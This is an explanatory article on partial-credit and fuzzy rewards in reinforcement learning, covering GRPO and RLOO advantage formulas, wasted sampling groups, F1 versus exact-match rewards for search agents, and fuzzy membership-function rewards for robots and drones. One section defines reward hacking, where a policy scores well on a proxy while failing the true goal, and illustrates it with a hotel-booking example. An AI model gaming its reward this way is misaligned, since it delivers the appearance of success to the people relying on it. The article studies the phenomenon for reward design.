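# Fuzzy and partial-credit rewards in reinforcement learning, and their pitfalls

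## What graded rewards are and how a learner uses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A scoring rule assigns a number, called the reward, to the result of each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use this method to train controllers for robots and simulated vehicles, and AI developers use it to train language models that have already learned to predict text. A binary reward has one value for full success and another for everything else. A graded reward also has intermediate values, called partial credit, for behaviour that is partly correct.

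A traveller asks a language model to find a hotel room for the night of 3 May, at no more than 150 euros and within a kilometre of the station. The model finds a room for that night next to the station, but it costs 190 euros, so it meets two of the three requirements. A binary reward gives this answer 0, and a graded reward equal to the fraction of requirements met gives it 0.67. Neither number measures what the room is worth to the traveller, who may be happy to spend another 40 euros or may have an employer who refunds nothing above 150. The designer still has to choose a number, and training depends only on that number.

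### Policy, expected reward and the policy gradient

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions or outputs, given as probabilities. For a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The usual measure of a policy is its expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that on the hotel request the policy finds a perfect room 10% of the time, one that meets two requirements 60% of the time, and one that meets none 30% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.1 under the binary rule and 0.5 under the graded one.

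Control tasks run over many steps, and the learner receives rewards along the way. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the standard definition of a policy's value for such tasks, which is the average total reward across the runs it may produce, with later rewards discounted. Language-model training is often simpler because the reward comes only once the answer is complete. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that it then makes more sense to treat the whole answer as one action than to treat each word fragment as a separate action.

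Policy-gradient methods raise the expected reward through many small changes to the model's parameters. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, samples an answer *y*, subtracts a baseline *b* from its reward *R*, and moves the parameters along

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*y*),

where π(*y*) is the probability of the answer under the policy and ∇ log π(*y*) is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The difference *R* − *b* is the advantage. A positive advantage pushes the answer's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. The baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled answer: probabilities always sum to one, so an equal bonus for every answer cancels out. A good baseline does make the updates less noisy.

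*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's expected reward as the baseline in its analysis. The 190-euro room then has an advantage of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 under the binary reward and 0.67 − 0.5 = +0.17 under the graded one, so the binary reward makes the answer rarer and the graded reward makes it more common. The increase under the graded reward is temporary in principle, because the advantage turns negative once the policy's average reward exceeds 0.67. Different answers also share the model's parameters, so an update for one answer changes the probabilities of similar ones, and the sign of an answer's advantage determines only the direction of its own contribution to the change in its probability.

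### Comparing answers within a group

Nobody knows the exact expected reward of a language model on a prompt, so training has to estimate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and compares them with one another. For an answer with reward *rᵢ* in a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

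GRPO advantage = (*rᵢ* − μ) / σ.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to the training of language models on human preferences, uses the other answers in the group as the baseline and does not divide:

RLOO advantage = *rᵢ* − (mean reward of the other answers).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give both formulas and note that the leave-one-out version (RLOO) is unbiased because the baseline for an answer does not depend on that answer. In a group of *N* answers, the RLOO advantage equals *N*/(*N* − 1) times the answer's reward minus the group mean, so an answer's advantage has the same sign under both formulas. The formulas differ in the size of the update each group produces.

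The table applies both to four answers to the hotel request. To get σ, it averages the squared deviations over all *N* answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by *N* − 1 instead would shrink every GRPO figure here by about 13%, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

| Requirements met | Binary reward | GRPO advantage (binary) | RLOO advantage (binary) | Graded reward | GRPO advantage (graded) | RLOO advantage (graded) |
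|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −1.34 | −0.67 |

The binary reward pushes down the three imperfect answers equally hard. The graded reward separates them and pushes up the answer that meets two requirements, along with the perfect one.

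GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards within each group, which matters a good deal for graded rewards. Suppose the four answers had earned 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO would give the best answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, exactly as it would for one perfect answer and three failures with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO keeps the scale, giving the best answer an advantage of 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. A designer may set two grades close together because the difference between them hardly matters. RLOO keeps that difference small, but GRPO magnifies it in any group where nothing else changes the reward.

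Binary rewards show a related effect. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, questions on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, have a low standard deviation and therefore produce larger advantages. A single correct answer among sixteen has a GRPO advantage of 3.87, against 1 for each correct answer when eight of the sixteen are correct. When all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under both formulas and the prompt contributes nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to σ so that the division remains possible.)

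Some training methods don't use graded rewards. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* discusses for comparison, discards incorrect sampled answers and trains on the answers it keeps with equal weight. GRPO and RLOO instead scale each update by the reward, so the amount of partial credit an answer receives affects the model's behaviour.

### Crisp and fuzzy sets

The mathematics of degrees is older than its use in rewards. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, began by observing that many everyday classes have no precise criterion of membership. An object either belongs to an ordinary set, which later writers call a crisp set, or it does not. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which assigns each object a grade between 0 and 1. Zadeh's example is the set of numbers "much greater than 1", for which he suggested a grade of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and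 1 for 500. He called such an assignment precise, though subjective. The written function is not vague, but another person could have written a different one.

A binary reward is the membership function of a crisp set, the fully correct answers. A graded reward with values from 0 to 1 can serve as the membership function of a fuzzy set, the good answers. In the hotel example, if the condition is "within a kilometre of the station", a room at 990 metres qualifies and one at 1,010 does not. A fuzzy reading of "close to the station" could give both rooms nearly the same grade, with grades falling along a straight line or a curve as distance increases. Zadeh also described how to turn grades back into verdicts using two thresholds. An object counts as a member if its grade is above the higher threshold and as a non-member if its grade is below the lower one, and its status is left open in between.

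A reinforcement-learning system can use fuzzy sets outside the reward. *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses them to write human advice into the policy. In its example rule, the car steers left if its deviation to the right is large. "Large" is a fuzzy set whose grade is 0 up to a deviation of 2 units and rises steadily to 1 at 4 units. The grade influences the policy's action preferences but does not change the reward.

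### A degree of correctness is not a probability of correctness

A grade of 0.5 means that an answer is half right. It differs from a probability of 0.5, which means either that a policy's answers are right half the time or that an observer does not know whether a given answer is right. Zadeh insisted on this distinction from the start, calling the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

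Fuzzy degrees and probabilities also combine differently. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, point out that in fuzzy logic the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, which is not true of probabilities. Under Zadeh's rule for "and", which takes the smaller degree, a room that is cheap to degree 0.5 and close to degree 0.5 is "cheap and close" to degree 0.5. If a room instead has a 0.5 probability of being cheap and a 0.5 probability of being close, the probability that it is both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on whether cheap rooms tend to be close.

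Maximising expected reward can treat reliable partial success and occasional full success as equally good. Consider a task with two requirements and a graded reward that gives 1 for meeting both and 0.5 for meeting one. A steady policy always meets exactly one requirement, while an erratic policy meets both on half of its attempts and neither on the other half. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but the designer very likely prefers one of them. If half a solution is useless, the erratic policy is much better, and a binary reward that gives 1 only for meeting both requirements would reflect this, with an expected reward of 0.5 for the erratic policy and 0 for the steady one. If total failure is dangerous, the steady policy is better, but the binary reward would still rank the erratic one higher. The reward for half a solution therefore determines how much partial success is worth relative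 to a chance of full success. A value of 0.3 would favour the erratic policy, and 0.7 would favour the steady one.

Two policies with the same expected reward can still fare differently in training. Four samples from the steady policy all earn 0.5, so their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Four samples from the erratic policy might earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO then assigns advantages of +1 and −1, and training makes the successful answers more likely. This helps only if the successful answers differ from the failed ones. If success depends on luck, as when a booking site randomly loses half of all requests, training raises and lowers the probability of the same answer equally often.

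### Where partial credit comes from

Designers draw intermediate values from at least four places, and a score of 0.5 means something different in each.

- **Distance to a target.** The designer measures an error, such as the gap between a room's price and 150 euros, and converts it into a score that falls as the error grows. What counts as 0.5 depends on the conversion.
- **Share of requirements met.** Li and colleagues define the pass rate of a program as the number of tests it passes divided by the number of tests. With *K* tests the reward can take the values 0, 1/*K*, 2/*K* and so on up to 1, and the binary reward pays 1 only at the top value. A score of 0.5 here depends on how someone divided the task into tests, and it treats every test as equally important. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, drops the equal weights.
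- **Progress along the way.** *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a trained model scores each step of a mathematical solution. After normalising these scores across the group, the method sets the advantage of each word fragment to the sum of the scores from the steps that end at or after it. A solution can thus collect credit for sound steps even if its final answer is wrong.
- **A judge's opinion.** Ahmadian and colleagues describe the common arrangement for human preferences: people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The training depends on the difference between two scores, so it gives no meaning to the zero point. A language model can also act as the judge directly and award, say, 7 out of 10.

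The judge is the reward source most likely to confuse how correct an answer is with how likely it is to be correct. It may return 0.5 both when it is certain that an answer is half right and when it cannot tell whether the answer is right, and the learner treats the two scores identically.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All of these scores are proxy rewards, meaning that they stand in for the intended goal during training. Binary rewards are usually proxies too. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for mathematics typically do not check the intermediate steps and that unit tests for code are never complete. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later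 proposed an outcome test, under which hacking has occurred when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a reference policy.

The hotel task is hackable in this sense. If the reward counts the requirements met, a policy that always finds a cheap room by the station for the wrong night earns 0.67, while one that finds a perfect room 60% of the time, and otherwise nothing suitable, earns 0.6. The traveller would choose the second policy, because a room on the wrong night is useless to them.

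A proxy can put single outcomes in the right order and still misrank gambles between them. Skalse and colleagues compare a smooth, bell-shaped true reward with a step-shaped proxy on a line of positions. As an illustration, suppose positions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse position above a better one. But an even chance of A or C has an expected true reward of 0.55, which is higher than B's 0.4, and an expected proxy reward of 0.5, which is lower than B's 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomising policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This standard is very strict, and they describe their own definitions as conservative. A pair counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected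 proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, even if training would never find that change.

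## What partial credit adds to a pass/fail signal

Designers accept the risks of a graded proxy because a pass/fail reward often provides no learning signal. On a hard task, most groups of sampled outputs contain no success. Every output in such a group earns 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Groups that carry no signal

Suppose a policy samples *G* outputs for a prompt and each one succeeds with probability *p*. A pass/fail reward gives them all the same score if all of them succeed or all of them fail, which happens with probability

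*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses the complement of this expression as the probability that a group produces an update. With *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 16, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85. So about 85% of groups produce no update, even though the policy solves the task once in a hundred attempts.

If 30% of the outputs are half right and earn 0.5, while 1% still earn 1 and the other 69% earn 0, a group is wasted only when all 16 outputs earn the same reward. Assuming the outputs are independent, the probability of that is 0.69¹⁶ + 0.30¹⁶ + 0.01¹⁶, so the share of wasted groups drops from 85% to roughly 0.3%. A pass/fail reward would need groups of 459 outputs to get the share below 1%.

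This gain occurs only on hard prompts. At *p* = 0.99, the formula again gives 85% wasted groups, but all 16 outputs in each of those groups are perfect, so giving failures half credit doesn't change any of their rewards.

Wasted groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with eight outputs per problem and found groups with no variation in reward at 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. Some of these groups come from problems the model always solves. They may account for the rise, and partial credit would not recover them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of problems with no correct output and found that it had a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. A weaker model fails on more problems anyway, so the correlation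 doesn't show how much the wasted groups reduce performance.

Some methods avoid wasted groups without changing the reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal after sampling them and fills the batch with new prompts. Every group in the batch then gives a usable comparison, but the policy still learns nothing from the prompts on which it always fails. Partial credit instead raises the fraction of prompts whose sampled rewards vary, a measure defined in *SCOPE-RL* (2026).

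More variation does not guarantee that the policy learns the task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. They tried methods with denser rewards, with incentives for diverse outputs and with finer assignment of credit, and none of them got training past zero success. Adding easier examples to the training set did, with the same learning algorithm. Partial credit helps when the behaviour that earns it lies on the way to a full solution, and the formula above says nothing about that. (A policy may also settle on partly correct outputs and stay there.)

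### What normalisation does to small grades

Many rewards include small amounts of partial credit, such as 0.1 for an answer in the required format, that designers usually intend to have little influence. GRPO can give them a large influence anyway, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. In a group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, the best output gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if its reward were 1.

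The small grade loses this influence when the group contains a better output. With rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 1, GRPO gives the output that earned 0.1 an advantage of −0.42 and the perfect one +1.72. But on hard prompts, full successes are rare. At *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 16, 85% of groups contain none. If there is only one intermediate grade, GRPO computes the same advantages in those groups whether that grade is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so the designer's choice of number has no effect on most of the updates.

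Limiting the size of the bonus does not solve the problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned a small bonus for predicting their next observation. The bonus could change a run's total reward by at most a fixed amount λ, but normalisation still turned it into large advantages, and the paper reports that agents trained this way with GRPO collapsed.

The division magnifies noise in the same way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus random error. If the outputs in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is error, and the division scales that error up to the size of a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

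Two experiments suggest that the effect of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation matters for graded rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, removing the division raised a GRPO-trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. Those rewards came from a learned model and were noisy. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the Dr. GRPO variant keeps the group mean as its baseline and omits the division. Dr. GRPO differs from RLOO only by a constant factor.

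### Exact match against word overlap

Question answering allows a fairly direct comparison of pass/fail and graded rewards, because the same reference answer supports both. An exact-match reward pays 1 if the answer agrees with the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Token F1 measures the overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

The table shows both applied to a question about when Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja, with the reference answer "12 December 1991". The last column adds a format floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no word with the reference.

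| Answer | Exact match | F1 | F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| December 1991 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 December 1981 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1976 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| (no answer) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

F1 gives credit to correct but incomplete answers. It also scores a full date that is wrong by ten years higher than the correct year alone, so it is a rough proxy for correctness. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) objects to exact match for penalising correct answers that are worded differently, and calls F1 the more common training reward for such agents.

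*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model separately under each of the three rewards and changed nothing else. The model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, and it could query a copy of Wikipedia several times before answering. Training used GRPO with five outputs per question on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four linked facts. Each reward had three training runs with different random seeds, and the trained models were tested on seven question-answering benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. The exact-match reward was the same as in *Search-R1* (2025), which trained a larger search agent by rewarding only the final answer, with no reward for format.

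The runs had different lengths, so Jayadas and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The figures are average exact-match scores on the seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

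The exact-match reward came last at all three seeds, even when answers were scored by exact match. It also came last on average F1 and on a lenient measure that accepts any answer containing the reference. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last at all three seeds with probability 1/27, or 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match as the reward to test but had not registered a prediction that it would lose, and they also give a more cautious 0.111, the probability that any one of the three rewards comes last every time. The two F1 rewards were too close to rank.

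On the four benchmarks that need several linked facts, the exact-match policies scored lower mostly because more of their attempts ended without a usable answer. This happened in 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. When they did finish, their answers were no worse, and those given after two searches were exactly right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% and 34.1%.

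Jayadas and colleagues suspect wasted groups, but they could not test this directly because they didn't log the variation within groups. Their other figures allow a rough check. Early in training, between 4.5% and 4.8% of outputs matched exactly. With five outputs per group, the formula gives a share of wasted groups under exact match of at least 78%, and differences in difficulty between questions can only raise it. When the match rate peaked at 20 to 22%, the share was still about 30% by the same calculation. The exact-match runs also had the smallest gradients at every seed, which is consistent with a weak signal. How much F1 helped at the start is less clear. The average F1 reward was then only 0.072, against 0.045 for exact match, and nearly three quarters of the very first outputs contained no valid answer for F1 to grade.

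The floor applies to some of those early groups. If one output in five is a well-formed wrong answer and the other four never finish, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.0, the same as an exact answer would get among four failures. A reward of 0.1 can therefore train the policy to finish, which is consistent with the low rate of unfinished attempts under the floor. At seed 42 the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match improved by only 0.9 points over plain F1, and at seed 44 plain F1 did better. The floor also makes training curves misleading. At seed 44 the run with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because it received rewards for well-formed wrong answers.

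This floor also has a small defect. It replaces only an F1 of zero, so a 30-word answer that contains the one-word reference earns 0.06, less than a well-formed answer with nothing right in it. This is rare because answers are usually short.

The experiment covers only one model and one training set, over little more than half a pass through the data at the 180-step comparison. Jayadas and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates every score, and they consider only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect. With more training, the exact-match run at that seed recovered to 0.318 and overtook F1 with the floor, so the gap may partly reflect slower early learning with exact match. Larger groups might also have helped as much as a denser reward. The result is decent evidence that exact match is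 a poor default for a small model on hard questions, but weak evidence about larger models.

### When the policy stops answering

An earlier study, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), got the opposite result. It trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in the Search-R1 setting and tested them on the same seven benchmarks. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which derives its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. Training with plain F1 as the reward led to lower scores than training with exact match at both sizes, though only barely at 3B. The figures are again average exact-match scores.

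| Model | F1 | Exact match | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.321 |

The training logs show sharp drops in score during the F1 runs, each coinciding with a fall in the share of questions the policy answered. Accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They corrected it by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the policy gave no answer and another 0.1 when it ran no search. With these penalties, F1 overtook exact match. They did not try the penalties with exact match, so the comparison doesn't show how much of F1's lead comes from partial credit.

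Their explanation is that a wrong answer and a missing one both earn 0, so the policy has no incentive to give an answer it expects to be wrong. This can't fully explain answer avoidance, because exact match has the same flaw and rewards fewer answers, yet it was the more stable reward here. The policy also gains nothing by not answering, since F1 is never negative and an answer always has some chance of earning credit. The proxy reward fell along with the quality of the results, so answer avoidance is a training failure rather than reward hacking. The problem is not specific to F1, since Xu and colleagues also saw refusals after a collapse under exact match, when their prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before acting.

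The penalty for not answering and the format floor have much the same effect. Both put a gap of 0.1 between a well-formed wrong answer and no answer, and subtracting a baseline removes any constant difference between the two schemes. Other search agents include a gap in their rewards from the start. *LeTS* (2025) gives a reward of 0.9 × F1 + 0.1 for output in the correct format and 0 otherwise, while *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives F1 for the correct format and −1 otherwise.

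The size of the penalty for malformed outputs matters when a group is mixed. Suppose a group of five has one output with an F1 of 0.5, three well-formed wrong answers that score 0, and one malformed output with no answer. With a penalty of 0.1, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of −0.37. With a penalty of 1, the group mean falls below zero and the wrong answers get +0.20. The heavy penalty therefore makes wrong answers more likely as long as some outputs are malformed.

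### What might separate the two results

The optimiser is one possible explanation. Xu and colleagues sampled only one output per question in their reward comparison, so they could not benefit from partial credit's main advantage under GRPO, which is that it provides a learning signal when every output in a group would get the same pass/fail score. The starting point also differed. The 0.8B model began with most of its outputs unfinished and very few exact matches, and a pass/fail signal is weakest under those conditions.

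Model size alone does not explain the reversal. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model and found that rewarding F1 worked far better than rewarding exact match. The averages over three benchmarks were 60.6% and 39.7%, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference. Nearly all of the gap came from two of them. However, the exact-match reward was either +1 or −1, while F1 ran from 0 to 1, so the two rewards differed in scale as well as in density. The training also subtracted 2 for a malformed output, which heavily penalises not answering. This penalty may prevent answer avoidance, but it doesn't seem necessary, because the models that Jayadas and colleagues trained on plain F1 kept answering without it.

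Those runs may have been too short. Xu and colleagues describe their first 250 steps as stable, which is 128,000 outputs at 512 per step. The longest run of Jayadas and colleagues produced about 99,000 outputs, from 310 steps of 320 each. The number of outputs is a crude measure of training time across different models and optimisers, so this is only a possibility. Jayadas and colleagues leave open what triggers answer avoidance. None of the three studies crossed reward with optimiser. Xu and colleagues compared rewards only under PPO, and compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE only under exact match.

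## Turning closeness into a score with membership functions

For word overlap, the F1 formula determines how much a half-right answer is worth. Physical tasks usually have no such formula, so the designer has to choose a curve that maps measured error to reward. Fuzzy set theory provides a small set of such curves.

### From a distance to a grade

Suppose a robot must stop at a mark on the floor. The designer first chooses what to measure, here the distance *d* between the robot and the mark once the robot has stopped. The closest distance during the run would be a poor choice, since a robot that drove over the mark and into a wall would get a full score. Next, the designer decides which distances earn a full score and which earn nothing. If the robot only has to hand over a parcel, stopping 5 cm away may be as good as stopping on the mark, so every stop within 5 cm scores 1. Stops too far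 away to be useful, say 50 cm or more, score 0. Finally, the designer chooses the curve that the score follows between 5 cm and 50 cm.

A trapezoid joins them with a straight line. With full marks up to *a* and none beyond *b*,

μ(*d*) = 1 if *d* ≤ *a*; (*b* − *d*) / (*b* − *a*) if *a* < *d* < *b*; 0 if *d* ≥ *b*.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 50, a stop at 20 cm earns 30/45, or 0.67. A Gaussian replaces the corners with a bell curve of width σ:

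μ(*d*) = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²).

It reaches 1 only at the mark itself and never quite reaches 0. A sigmoid suits a soft limit better than a target:

μ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *c*))).

The grade is 0.5 at distance *c*, and *k* sets how steeply it falls around *c*. The table uses a Gaussian of width 20 cm and a sigmoid with *c* = 25 cm and *k* = 0.2 per cm. The "gain" columns give the extra reward for stopping one centimetre closer.

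| Distance | Trapezoid | Gain | Gaussian | Gain | Sigmoid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 20 cm | 0.67 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.030 | 0.73 | 0.037 |
| 50 cm | 0.00 | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 cm | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | almost 0 | 0.00 | almost 0 |

### The slope is the incentive

The three curves give fairly similar grades, but they differ a good deal in how much a small improvement raises the grade, and that increase drives learning. Where a curve is steep, a slightly better stop earns visibly more than a slightly worse one, but where it is flat, both earn the same and the reward doesn't steer the learner toward either.

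The trapezoid has the same slope between 5 and 50 cm. The Gaussian is steepest one width from the mark, and its slope decreases in both directions from there. If an untrained robot typically stops a metre away, the trapezoid gives it only zeros.

The Gaussian gives distant stops almost no reward, but GRPO magnifies even tiny differences between rewards. Four stops at 90, 95, 100 and 105 cm earn Gaussian rewards between 0.000001 and 0.00004. The best of them would get an advantage of 1.67 without the small constant in GRPO's denominator, but a constant of 0.0001 cuts that to 0.22. Whether the robot learns from these stops therefore depends on the constant, and few designers would expect that setting to determine how far away their reward still works.

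A wider curve gives a useful signal at greater distances but is nearly flat close to the target. A Gaussian of width 100 cm gives 0.61 at a metre and 0.98 at 20 cm, so closing the last 20 cm adds only 0.02. A designer can add a wide curve to a narrow one, or use exp(−*d*), which is steepest at the target and flattens gradually with distance.

The flat top of the trapezoid can be deliberate. If the position sensor is accurate only to a few centimetres, a curve that keeps rising to the centre rewards measurement error. Even with a flat top, a robot whose stops scatter by a few centimetres gets more reward on average by aiming nearer the middle, because aiming for the edge of the region loses reward on some attempts.

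### Fuzzy goals before fuzzy rewards

Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, considered decisions in which the goals or the constraints are fuzzy, though the system under control need not be. One example is the constraint that a cost should not be substantially higher than a given amount. A membership function assigns each option a degree to which it satisfies this constraint, and a planner with access to the function can search for an option with a high degree. A reinforcement learner has less information, because it receives only the degrees for the attempts it has made.

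Walking robots were an early application. Zhou and Meng (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fuzzy Evaluative Feedback for a Biped Robot*, replaced the usual evaluation signal with a fuzzy one. A fall is a clear failure, but it comes too late to show which movement caused it. A controller can measure loss of balance throughout a step.

Katić (2012), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning Control Approach for Biped Walking*, later combined a policy-gradient method with feedback that included fuzzy information about errors in the zero-moment point, the point on the ground where the forces on the foot don't tend to tip the robot over. The learner ran alongside a conventional controller and was tested in simulation on a model of a humanoid robot with 36 degrees of freedom. Other engineers wrote whole sets of fuzzy rules for the reward. In simulated robot football, for instance, the reward depended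 on the ball's distance and angle from the player.

### From if-then rules to one number

Rules become useful when the right grade depends on two quantities at once. In *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated racing drone to fly through a series of gates. A good pilot flies fast between gates and slows down in front of them, so neither speed nor distance can be graded on its own. Their reward favours high speed far from the gate and low speed near it. At comparable speeds, it also favours being closer, so that the drone doesn't slow down early.

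This example, with invented numbers, respects these preferences. The degree to which a drone is "near" falls linearly from 1 at the gate to 0 at 2 metres, and the degree of "far" is 1 minus the degree of "near". Likewise, the degree of "slow" falls linearly from 1 at a standstill to 0 at 4 metres per second, and the degree of "fast" is 1 minus the degree of "slow". A drone half a metre from the gate and moving at 2 metres per second is therefore near to degree 0.75, far to degree 0.25, and both slow and fast to degree 0.5. *KoGuN* by Zhang and colleagues sets the strength of a rule with two conditions to the smaller of their degrees, which gives the following strengths.

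| Condition | Strength | Reward assigned by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Near and slow | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Near and fast | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Far and fast | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Far and slow | 0.25 | 0.0 |

All four rules apply to some extent, and the system has to turn them into one reward. Sugeno inference, in its simplest form, averages the assigned rewards with the strengths as weights:

(0.50 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.0) / 1.50 = 0.65.

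If the drone slows to 1 metre per second, its reward rises to 0.70. If it keeps its original speed but is 2 metres away, it gets 0.25.

In Mamdani inference, the conclusion of each rule is itself a fuzzy set, such as "about 0.7". Suppose each set is a triangle that peaks at the assigned reward and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.3 on either side. The method cuts off each triangle at the height of its rule's strength, overlays the cut shapes, and uses the horizontal position of the combined shape's centre of gravity as the reward. The same drone gets 0.59.

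The two methods' scores differ by 0.06 here, although the rules are identical. Mamdani inference also narrows the range of scores. A drone in the ideal state, with only the first rule active, gets 0.9 rather than 1, and a drone in the worst state gets 0.1 rather than 0, because the centre of gravity of a triangle lies away from its edge. This narrower range makes the fuzzy part of the reward count for less relative to any other terms.

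### The drone experiment

Şahin and colleagues compared a Mamdani fuzzy reward, a Sugeno fuzzy reward and a non-fuzzy reward. All three included a bonus for each gate passed, a large penalty for collisions, a term for flying at the gate squarely, and a reward for hovering at the end point that decays as exp(−distance). For approaching the gate, the non-fuzzy reward used potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in closeness from one step to the next, while the fuzzy rewards used their grade for speed and distance.

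Şahin and colleagues trained the policies using PPO, with five random seeds for each reward and course. The easy course had six gates, 60 cm wide and all at the same height. The medium course had eight gates of varying height, closer together. The hard course had gates 45 cm wide, set at angles of up to 60 degrees, and the drone was 32.5 cm across. The researchers kept the fuzzy rules the same across courses and tested every trained policy in 5,000 runs.

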